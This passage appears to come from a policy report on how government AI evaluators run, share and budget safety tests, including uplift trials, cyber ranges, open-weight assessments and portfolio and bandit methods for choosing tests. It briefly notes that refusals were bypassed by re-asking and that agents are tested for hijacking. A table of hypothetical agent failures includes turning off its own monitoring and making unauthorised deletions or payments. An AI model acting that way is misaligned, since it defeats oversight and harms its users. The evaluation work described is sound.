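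Researchers can reuse the task as well. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was only a pilot, but because its design compares two models, the next study can use the same task without including a group that has no AI, which is becoming an unrealistic comparison for programmers.

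All this assumes that a government can still act after the release. A company can tighten the safeguards on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A trial of a closed model may still give useful warning about open models, which AISI reported in December 2025 were four to eight months behind. Active Site took just under eight months from its first session to publication, so a government that waited for the paper might have had no warning before open models caught up. An evaluator that took part in the trial could have told ministers months earlier.

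### What result would change a decision?

An evaluator could use the forecasting study to set thresholds before a trial begins. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned Active Site's results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%.

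If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would add $4 billion to the expected loss. A government that used the result to remove just 1% of that extra risk would reduce the expected loss by $40 million, about 20 times the cost of Active Site's trial. But if the trial had a 5% chance of finding an effect that large, the expected saving would be $2 million, roughly what the trial cost.

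The forecasters thought a large effect was unlikely. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That was before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures came from mistakes that newer models no longer make, so a repeat now looks more valuable than it did then.

### Do novices and harmless tasks represent real attackers?

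Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, and they can't recruit terrorists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore asks evaluators to explain how they chose the task and to give as much detail as they safely can. It also warns that employees of AI companies, who are convenient volunteers, may have more technical skill than many attackers.

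Active Site's volunteers had some advantages over a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the researchers had split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory and connect the steps, but might also work for longer than eight weeks or find an experienced partner. Nobody knows whether these differences make the trial's estimate too high or too low.

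Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. People with training can ask better questions and catch more mistakes, so a model might make them dangerous sooner than it would novices. The company trials with PhD-level biologists tested only written work. Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and it isn't obvious how to score original research.

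On the other hand, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, novices are worth studying, and governments shouldn't rely on inexperience to protect the public.

The studies carry some risk. Volunteers in a laboratory trial learn real techniques, and an attacker could learn from a detailed report where AI helps most. Active Site had approval from an ethics board and used a harmless virus. It also asked a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing. A government evaluator would need similar checks, and should probably keep the transcripts secret even if it publishes the success rates.

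### Run, share or skip?

A small evaluator should skip an uplift study if officials would do the same thing whatever the result, as they probably would for AI help with known biological weapons. It also doesn't need a trial with novices when a model can do the whole job alone, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Zero Energy range. A trial may still be useful for crimes such as fraud, because a person often has to carry them out. AISI plans studies that compare AI with internet search for crime and cyber tasks.

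An evaluator should also skip the study if it can't afford enough participants to detect the effect it cares about. An inconclusive result can do harm, because a minister may take "no significant difference" to mean that there is no danger.

Laboratory trials cost too much for a body like the US center to run every year, so they are better shared. Several governments and companies could pay for one trial that tests several models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helped fund Active Site, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design without giving it control. A government partner should ask for the same independence from companies, access to the raw data, and a say in which cheap tests will be calibrated against the volunteers' results. It should also agree beforehand what level of uplift would lead to action.

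An evaluator should run its own study when it has something that others lack, such as early access to a model without safeguards or classified knowledge of how attackers work. It should choose a written or computer-based task, expect an effect of around 20 percentage points, and need the result for a pending decision. Such a study, with 118 people, would cost about $370,000, less than 4% of the US center's appropriation. If the evaluator can get transcripts from an earlier trial, it should first ask the new model the participants' questions and check the answers, which would cost far less than recruiting new participants.

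## What do governments test now, and what do they leave to others?

AI companies do most of the testing of their own models, and universities and nonprofits write many of the test tasks. Government evaluators mostly add tests that need secret information, early access to a model or independence from its developer. The mix varies between countries, partly for political reasons.

Governments rarely publish how much they spend on each threat domain. Outsiders have to rely on reports, presentations and agreements, which can show that an evaluator does a kind of work but not how much of its budget goes to it. For example, AISI publishes a lot about cyber, but cyber tests are cheap to run once built. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19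 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with each model would cost less than paying a specialist for three hours. Weapons tests can cost far more, and they can lead to fewer publications because the details could help an attacker.

### What the US center tests

The US center tests models for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. According to NIST's March presentation, it also measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, tests how well AI agents resist hijacking, and runs "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models. For the hijacking tests, staff built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of AI-generated files.

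The center borrows experts from other agencies for its national security work. It does this through a task force it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In March the other members were the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The task force is meant to use their specialists in tests and pass the findings to agencies that need them. With money for about 22 staff, the center couldn't hire experts in all these fields itself. The presentation lists the task force's members and goals but not how many people the agencies lend or how many models they have tested, so it's unclear how much testing TRAINS does.

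The center's best-documented work is on Chinese models. It has published at least six reports on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It also works quickly. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release.

These reports may exaggerate how much of the center's time goes to China, because its agreements with American developers keep the results of tests on their models confidential, and since June it has also been under orders not to publish some of its work.

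### The halt to publication

In June, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was expected to keep testing models internally.

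The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build classified cyber tests. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let the center publish again. He argued in his letter that outside researchers build on the center's findings, and that businesses can use its reports on DeepSeek's security flaws to avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

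The halt seems to cover only reports about American models. In November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes reports from July on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. Readers can still learn a little about American models because the center uses them for comparison in its reports on Chinese models.

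The voluntary testing framework mentioned in section 2 has also stayed secret. The administration refused to release key documents about it, despite reaching an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps money.

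Both could happen, and section 2's worked example shows how they might cancel out. If closer ties raised the share of results that officials follow from one in ten to three in ten, the value of each test would triple, from about £0.9m to £2.6m. But if political pressure also led the center to miss 35% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the whole gain would disappear.

### What AISI tests, and who lets it

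AISI puts more of its published effort into testing leading models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI also studies persuasion, crime and loss of control, as section 3 described, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Its cyber program is the easiest for outsiders to follow. In spring 2026 it had 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels, in addition to its simulated networks. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

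AISI depends on American companies' goodwill for much of this work. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

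The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two press reports, so the interruption may have been longer.

AISI could again have no time to test a model before its release, because the 30 days of early access in the June order come before other partners get the model (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). This would happen if a company used all 30 days and then gave the model to its partners and the public at the same time.

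The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a developer that refuses access. The office is better known for rules such as the code of practice than for its own tests. The Act leaves routine testing to developers, who must evaluate their most capable models and assess the risks. This requires fewer government testers, but the office still needs enough of them to recognize a bad company test.

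### Testing models that anyone can download

An evaluator can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. AISI could therefore have kept testing Chinese models even if American companies had withheld theirs for a year. Defenders can learn from the results what attackers will soon be able to use, and businesses can use them to decide what to buy, but the results can't lead to a recall.

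The British and American evaluators have both compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the US result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives those for GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator and type of test | Result | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
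| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US center, overall ability | Behind the leading US models | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US center, overall ability | Similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US center, cyber | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
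| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek's model looks five or eight months behind depending on what the evaluator measured, and a headline that gives one number for the gap leaves out that difference. AISI trusts its comparison on the ranges less, because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

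Testing an open-weight model's safeguards is usually less useful, because users can remove them. AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. But the US center tests whether outsiders can hijack agents built on these models. These tests matter to ordinary businesses, which have no reason to remove protections against hijacking. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist such attacks better than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested.

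The two governments tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They managed this in a week because they used two existing tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

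Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result on that test is running the model's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten tries. This shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in.

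The quick evaluation was less thorough because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, but this early estimate is still more useful to defenders than a thorough report in September would have been.

### Who should build which test?

Running a test and building it are separate jobs, and governments can share out the second one. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four approaches:

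| Who builds the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public evaluator alone | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to develop outside testers |
| A public evaluator with contractors | Specialist skill, with government oversight and access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Flexibility, replication, more testers in the long run | Less quality control and public accountability |
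| AI companies | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

To choose between them, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who could build the test. Four of their criteria concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs secret information
- how urgent it is
- whether the builder has good reasons to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

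- how much access to the model it needs
- what it costs
- what technical skill it takes
- how easily a government could check that the finished test works

They then ask which of the capable candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough. A company with a conflict of interest may still be a reasonable choice if a government would quickly notice a bad test.

For example, they would have governments build tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because these tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. For uplift studies that use unclassified information, and for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to a model, they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to build tests too.

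The uplift example depends partly on a guess that such studies would be relatively cheap. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so a small evaluator could fund a share of one such trial but not several competing ones. Outside groups still seem best suited to run the trial because they have the laboratories and the experience.

The cyber recommendation fits ExploitBench well, since a university built it and two governments could use it at once. It fits AISI's Zero Energy range less well, because AISI built that range with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which knows how attackers behave against well-defended networks. A private range is also less likely to end up in a model's training data. So governments can borrow tests of common hacking skills and build the ones that draw on what their own security agencies know.

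Applied to the tests in the earlier sections, the criteria suggest roughly this division:

| Test | What is scarce | Best builder | What the public evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests using classified data | Security clearances, secret data | Government | The whole test |
| Large automated attacks on safeguards | Deep access, computing | AI company | Reruns of a sample, plus attacks by its own experts |
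| How much AI speeds up a company's research | Internal records | AI company | Checks on the records |
| Common hacking skills | Security researchers | University or contractor | Private tasks and independent runs |
| Laboratory uplift trials | Laboratories, trial staff | Nonprofit | Part of the money, and early access to models |

A company's deep access is hard to replace, but a government can sometimes arrange access for others. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that evaluators negotiate with AI companies on behalf of outside testers. Testers who negotiate for themselves might soften their findings to keep a customer. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend technology that lets outsiders test a model without seeing trade secrets, and mention OpenMined as a promising developer. The US center has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's list of publications.

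That is one of many such agreements. By March the center had arrangements with Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and others, and with more than 290 organizations through a consortium. The agreements can give it data on how AI is spreading, as well as the private benchmarks mentioned in section 4. It can also improve a partner's benchmark and share the new version, so it doesn't have to write every test from scratch. But signing an agreement is easy, and the number of partners is a poor measure of how much testing they do together.

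### When is a second test worth paying for?

When two governments test the same model, each may catch the other's mistakes, but the second test may waste money if both would make the same ones.

In section 2's worked example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity was worth £8.6m. Suppose another government runs an equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, and officials require safeguards if either test flags the model. Together the tests catch 96% of dangerous models and clear 81% of harmless ones. The pair is worth £13.1m, so the second test adds about £4.5m. If both governments use the same tasks and prompts, and so always make the same mistakes, the second test adds nothing.

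Both governments separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Their agreement looks like a useful check to the extent that they used different tasks, though both evaluations could still contain the same errors. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is popular with other national institutes and with evaluators in the US. Using it saves them from writing their own, but a bug in it could affect many results at once.

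Joint tests cost less than separate ones but provide less of a check. That tradeoff made sense for Kimi K3 because the two governments had only days to test it. When they expect to study a model for months, they could share one set of tasks, so that their scores are comparable, and each keep a private set.

A second test is also worth little if nobody compares the results. The June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers. If the US center can see them, it can check each set of results against the other. Otherwise, the government may be paying twice for the same answer, or getting two different answers without noticing.

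Sharing is easiest inside one government. TRAINS could let a virologist at the National Institutes of Health and an engineer at the Department of Energy work on one test instead of two. Sharing between governments is harder when it involves unreleased models or details of weapons, but governments can at least exchange methods. An international network of AI institutes has published a list of good practices and open questions in measurement. In November the US center released draft advice on uplift studies, open for public comment until February 22, 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). If other evaluators follow the final version, their small studies should be easier to combine.

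### Frontier developers or everyone else?

Some of this work serves people who will never see an unreleased model, and evaluators disagree about how much of it to do.

Government evaluators have good reason to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. New dangers usually appear in those models first, and open-weight models catch up some months later, so defenders can also learn what to prepare for from one good test of a leading model. A fix made before release protects every user. A public evaluator can sometimes get early access that a hospital or a private testing firm can't, so its specialists are hard to replace. If they spend time helping local councils choose chatbots, they have less time for this work.

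Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should nevertheless do more to help others, because it can no longer count on early access. They want AISI to help British firms become trusted testers, turn Inspect into an industry standard, and help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service could then use those requirements to certify firms. Ministers would need to widen AISI's mandate for this.

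They argue partly that testing could become a large British industry, citing a government estimate of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That is a reason for a business ministry to spend money, but a weak reason to take security researchers off other work. Their point about access is stronger. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry about relying too heavily on one public body, which could lose its funding, and want governments to build up a range of independent testers.

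Regulators and public services also need different tests. A tax office buying a model wants to know whether it misreads documents, leaks personal data or can be hijacked by hidden instructions in an email. The model's ability to plan a 32-step network attack matters much less for that purchase. The US government has started to address this through the center's agreement to support testing when agencies buy AI through USAi, a federal platform. Separately, NIST launched a program in July that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

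The cost depends on how an evaluator helps. Advising 100 public bodies, with one specialist spending three weeks on each, would occupy about six people for a year, more than a quarter of the staff the US center can afford. Publishing software, guidance or a report on a popular open-weight model costs about the same for ten users as for 10,000. A small evaluator can therefore serve other users mainly by publishing, and leave individual advice to accredited firms or the agencies that buy the models.

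An evaluator in a country without a leading AI company may have to choose differently. It can seldom expect access to a model before release, so it gives up less by working on open-weight models and helping its own public services. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could build and run the most critical tests for the others. The September request to OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason for those other countries to keep some testers of their own.

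## How could a small evaluator divide a year's budget?

Suppose an evaluator has $10m for the year, about what the US center gets, and holds $1m in reserve. It can choose among six programs. In the table, value means the expected reduction in losses, estimated as in section 2, and costs include staff. All the figures are invented.

| Program | Cost | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening suite | $1.5m | $12m | $8.00 |
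| Cyber agentic tests | $3m | $18m | $6.00 |
| Red-teaming of biological safeguards | $2m | $11m | $5.50 |
| Laboratory uplift study | $4m | $20m | $5.00 |
| Loss-of-control agentic tests | $2.5m | $10m | $4.00 |
| Persuasion study | $1m | $2m | $2.00 |

All six would cost $14m, so the evaluator has to leave some out. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a traveler who wants to pack the most valuable load that a bag can hold. The evaluator looks for the set of programs with the highest

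total value = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₆x₆,

as long as

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₆x₆ ≤ $9m,

where v is a program's value, c is its cost, and x is 1 if the evaluator runs the program and 0 if it doesn't.

Six programs make only 64 possible sets, so a spreadsheet can check them all. The best set is screening, cyber, red-teaming and loss of control, which costs exactly $9m and is worth $51m. The second-best is screening, cyber and the uplift study, worth $50m. If the uplift study were worth $22m instead of $20m, this second set would be the best, at $52m.

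A common shortcut is to fund the programs with the highest value per dollar until the money runs out. That finds the best set here, but it can fail when programs are large. If the uplift study were worth $22m, it would tie with red-teaming at $5.50 of value per dollar. The shortcut would give no reason to prefer either, but choosing red-teaming would lead to a set worth $51m, compared with $52m for the uplift study.

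When programs are large, a small budget increase can also add a lot of value. If the evaluator spent its whole $10m, the best set of programs would be worth $53m. With $10.5m, it could run screening, cyber, red-teaming and the uplift study, which together would be worth $61m. It could also afford these four if another government paid half the cost of the uplift study and both got the full results, since its own bill would fall to $8.5m. Finding a partner would then be worth $10m, far more than the evaluator could gain by refining its estimates.

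### What the simple model leaves out

The first problem is that staff can't easily switch fields. A budget of $9m supports about 20 people at about $454,000 each, the figure implied by the Institute for Progress's formula, but a network security specialist can't run a virology trial. Suppose the evaluator has three biologists, and that screening needs one of them, red-teaming one, and the uplift study all three. The evaluator then can't run screening and the uplift study together, even if that combination has the highest value. The model can account for this with a limit on hours for each scarce skill.

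Some of the 20 also won't be testers. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean two or three people here.

Start-up costs can make a new program look worse than it is. Suppose $0.8m of the loss-of-control program's budget pays for secure test systems that last three years. The program would cost $2.5m in the first year and $1.7m in each of the next two. Over three years it would return $5.08 per dollar instead of $4, slightly more than the uplift study. An evaluator that plans one year at a time could keep rejecting such a program.

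The simple model also treats each program as all or nothing, but the first part of a program is often worth more than the rest. Suppose half of the cyber program costs $1.5m and provides $13m of its $18m value. Running that half alongside screening, red-teaming and the uplift study would cost $9m and provide $56m in value, more than any set in the original model. Program managers should therefore propose small, medium and large versions of each program.

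A program can be too small to be useful. An agentic test, for example, needs at least what AISI calls a minimum informative budget (see section 5). Returns also diminish faster in some programs than in others. IFP thinks work on backdoors and on resistance to attack could use many more staff before returns fell much, because this work is still open research. IFP assigns few people to tests of general ability, which companies already do well.

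Finally, some tests make others more useful. An uplift study, for example, can show what score on a screening suite should cause concern. The model can include this benefit as a bonus that counts only when the evaluator runs both programs. If the bonus is worth $3m, the value of the set with screening, cyber and the uplift study rises from $50m to $53m, making it the best set. The model can also subtract value when two programs would lead to the same decision. For example, red-teaming and an uplift study might both lead a developer to strengthen its biological safeguards.

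### Which programs survive different assumptions?

A $2m change in one estimate was enough to change the best set, and nobody can estimate the value of an uplift study that precisely. The evaluator should use ranges instead:

| Program | Range of plausible values |
|---|---|
| Screening suite | $10m to $14m |
| Cyber agentic tests | $16m to $20m |
| Red-teaming of biological safeguards | $9m to $13m |
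| Laboratory uplift study | $12m to $28m |
| Loss-of-control agentic tests | $7m to $13m |
| Persuasion study | $1.5m to $2.5m |

Robust portfolio modeling is a method for this situation, which Liesiö, Mild and Salo developed in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (2007). It drops a set of projects if another affordable set is at least as good whatever the true values turn out to be, and better for some of them. In the original model, 11 sets leave no room in the budget for another program. Only three survive:

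| Programs | Cost | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, cyber, red-teaming, loss of control | $9m | $42m | $51m | $60m |
| Screening, cyber, uplift study | $8.5m | $38m | $50m | $62m |
| Cyber, red-teaming, uplift study | $9m | $37m | $49m | $61m |

The first set has the highest middle value and the best worst case, so it is a sensible choice for a cautious evaluator.

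*RPM* (Mild, Liesiö and Salo, 2005) describes a "core index", the share of the surviving sets that include a given project. Cyber is in all three sets, so the evaluator can approve it right away. It can drop the persuasion study, which is in none. Screening, red-teaming and the uplift study are each in two, and loss of control is in one. The evaluator should spend its time improving the estimates for these four.

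The evaluator only needs to know whether the uplift study is worth more than $21m, the combined value of red-teaming and loss of control at their middle values. If every value from $12m to $28m is equally likely, learning the study's value before choosing would be worth about $1.5m. A pilot with a few dozen novices could be a good investment at a fraction of that price.

Cyber's place in every surviving set depends on its narrow range. If it might be worth as little as $12m, some sets without it would survive too. An evaluator can make almost any program look like a safe choice by giving it too narrow a range, so somebody outside the program should check the ranges.

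Public bodies face similar choices when they budget for maintenance. *Selecting infrastructure maintenance projects with Robust Portfolio Modeling* (2015) applies the method to annual budgets, where planners may choose dozens of projects from hundreds of candidates. An evaluator also needs to allow for uncertain costs and for projects that affect one another, as Liesiö, Mild and Salo's *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (2008) does.

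### What does a domain minimum cost?

Section 3 argued for a minimum budget in each domain with a credible path to extreme harm. In this example, the evaluator could require at least one program each for biology, cyber and loss of control. The best set in the original model already meets that rule, so adding it would not change which programs the evaluator chooses.

If the uplift study is worth $22m, the rule costs $1m, because the evaluator must swap a $52m set for a $51m one. If the evaluator can run half of the cyber program, the rule costs $5m, because it rules out the $56m set, which has nothing for loss of control. Once officials know the cost, they can decide openly whether to accept it. *Robust project portfolio management* (Demel, 2010) treats such minimums as "strategic buckets", shares of a budget set aside for each type of project, and considers the marginal value of each bucket.

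The evaluator should usually be willing to give up a few million dollars of estimated value to keep a minimum, because its estimates are least reliable in these domains. It can also look for a way to meet the rule that gives up less value. Screening, cyber and the uplift study leave $0.5m unspent, enough for one loss-of-control specialist. One person couldn't run a testing program but could study incidents and follow other evaluators' work. If a partner paid for half of the uplift study, the evaluator could afford screening, cyber, the uplift study and the full loss-of-control program for $9m. That set is worth $60m, only $1m less than the best set without the rule.

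### How big should the reserve be?

Developers sometimes release an important model with little warning, and an evaluator that has committed all its money must drop planned work to test it. Suppose a quick assessment costs $250,000, including a $105,000 red-teaming exercise, some agentic tests and a report. The $1m reserve would pay for four. If surprise releases arrive independently and average two a year, the evaluator would need more than four assessments in about 5% of years, rising to 18% if the average is three.

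Each extra assessment in the reserve is less likely to be used than the one before. If surprises average two a year, the evaluator would need the first reserved assessment in 86% of years and the fourth in 14%.

Keeping the reserve means giving up the persuasion study, which is worth $2m. With about two surprise assessments a year, the reserve is worthwhile if each is worth a little over $1m on average. If most of the money is left near the end of the year, the evaluator can spend it on a short job that is ready to start.

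Money alone won't help much in the week after a release, because the evaluator can't hire and vet a specialist that fast. It should keep about two people on work they can interrupt, such as updating old tests, and sign contracts with outside testers in advance. IFP suggests other sources of temporary help for the US center, including staff lent by partner agencies and money from a Commerce Department fund. The reserve may also have to cover an emergency inside the evaluator, like the security incident that stopped AISI's riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks.

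### Repeating proven tests or exploring neglected areas

Within each program, the evaluator has to choose between repeating tests that have found problems before and testing things it knows little about. Repeating earlier tests is likely to find more problems, but the evaluator could miss a danger in an area it never looked at. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the standard version of this choice, called the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler plays several slot machines without knowing how much each one pays. The gambler wants to play the best machine but can only find it by trying the others.

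A simple bandit rule is to spend 90% of the tests on whatever has the highest score so far and 10% on tests chosen at random. One possible score is

score = impact × (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2),

where impact is a rating of how serious a failure would be. The added 1 and 2 give an untested scenario a failure rate of 50%, so it gets an early try. Here is how four invented scenarios might score:

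| What the AI agent might do | Impact | Failures so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off its own monitoring | 5 | Not yet tested | 2.50 |
| Delete files without permission | 4 | 5 of 20 | 1.09 |
| Send money without permission | 5 | 1 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Misread a document | 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 |

Under the rule, the evaluator tests the monitoring scenario first. After three trials without a failure, that scenario's score drops to 1.00 and the evaluator moves on to deleted files. It shouldn't report that the agent is safe, because by the formula in section 5, an agent that passes three trials could still fail up to 63% of the time.

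Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested rules like this on 824 recorded trials of an AI agent in 70 airline customer-service scenarios. They weighted each failure by its impact, so a mistaken payment counted for more than a failed search. With 50 trials, an even split found 25% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. A rule much like the one above found 82%. The best method, which also used facts about each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, found 86%. With 700 trials, an even split found 81%, so a good rule helps most when there are few trials.

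The recorded agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and failed at least once in 46 of the 70 scenarios. Dangerous behavior in an evaluator's tests may be much rarer, which would give the rule fewer examples to learn from.

Greece used this approach for COVID-19 testing in summer 2020, when it could test only about a sixth of arriving households at the busiest time. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system they built for this in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. It used most tests on groups of travelers who seemed likely to be infected, but kept some for groups it had little data on, where infections could rise unnoticed. They estimate that it found 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, when there were fewer travelers and tests were less scarce, the figure fell to 1.36.

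The US tax agency uses some audits to learn how much people underpay and others to catch likely offenders. For the first purpose, it audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). When the researchers simulated auditing only the most suspicious returns, their estimates of total underpayment were badly biased. Also auditing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. But random audits burden honest taxpayers too, and the agency has faced pressure to cut them.

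Section 4 showed that a small evaluator would learn almost nothing by deep-testing a few random models a year. It can explore new kinds of failure instead. Spending 10% of each program's budget on this would cost $0.9m, or about two people's time. Pilots have start-up costs, so the evaluator should probably finish one before starting the next. *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming* (Guha and Munagala, 2008) supports this approach, showing that a plan can explore each option in turn, without going back to any, and still come within a constant factor of the best possible plan.

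A bandit rule is a poor way to divide money between threat domains. It would keep moving money to cyber, because cyber tests produce findings every month while a biological program may go years without any outside evidence that it prevented harm. The evaluator should set the domain minimums first and use the rule only to choose tests within each program.

### When to retire a test

An evaluator can't afford to develop new tests if it keeps running every old one. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 public and private benchmarks could no longer reliably separate the top models. This was already true of 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years.

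Akhtar and colleagues measure the problem with a saturation index:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ margin of error.

The margin of error is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, based on the square root of the number of questions. On a 400-question test, top scores of 80% and 60% give a low index of 0.14, while scores of 96% and 92% give a high index of 0.75.

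Keeping a benchmark private may not prevent saturation. In the study, private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although only four were private. Larger tests were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

In February, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems it had published in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI checked the problems that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. These faulty problems made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so the best models may have been near the highest score they could legitimately get.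 Some problems and solutions had also leaked into training data.

A public evaluator could adopt these rules:

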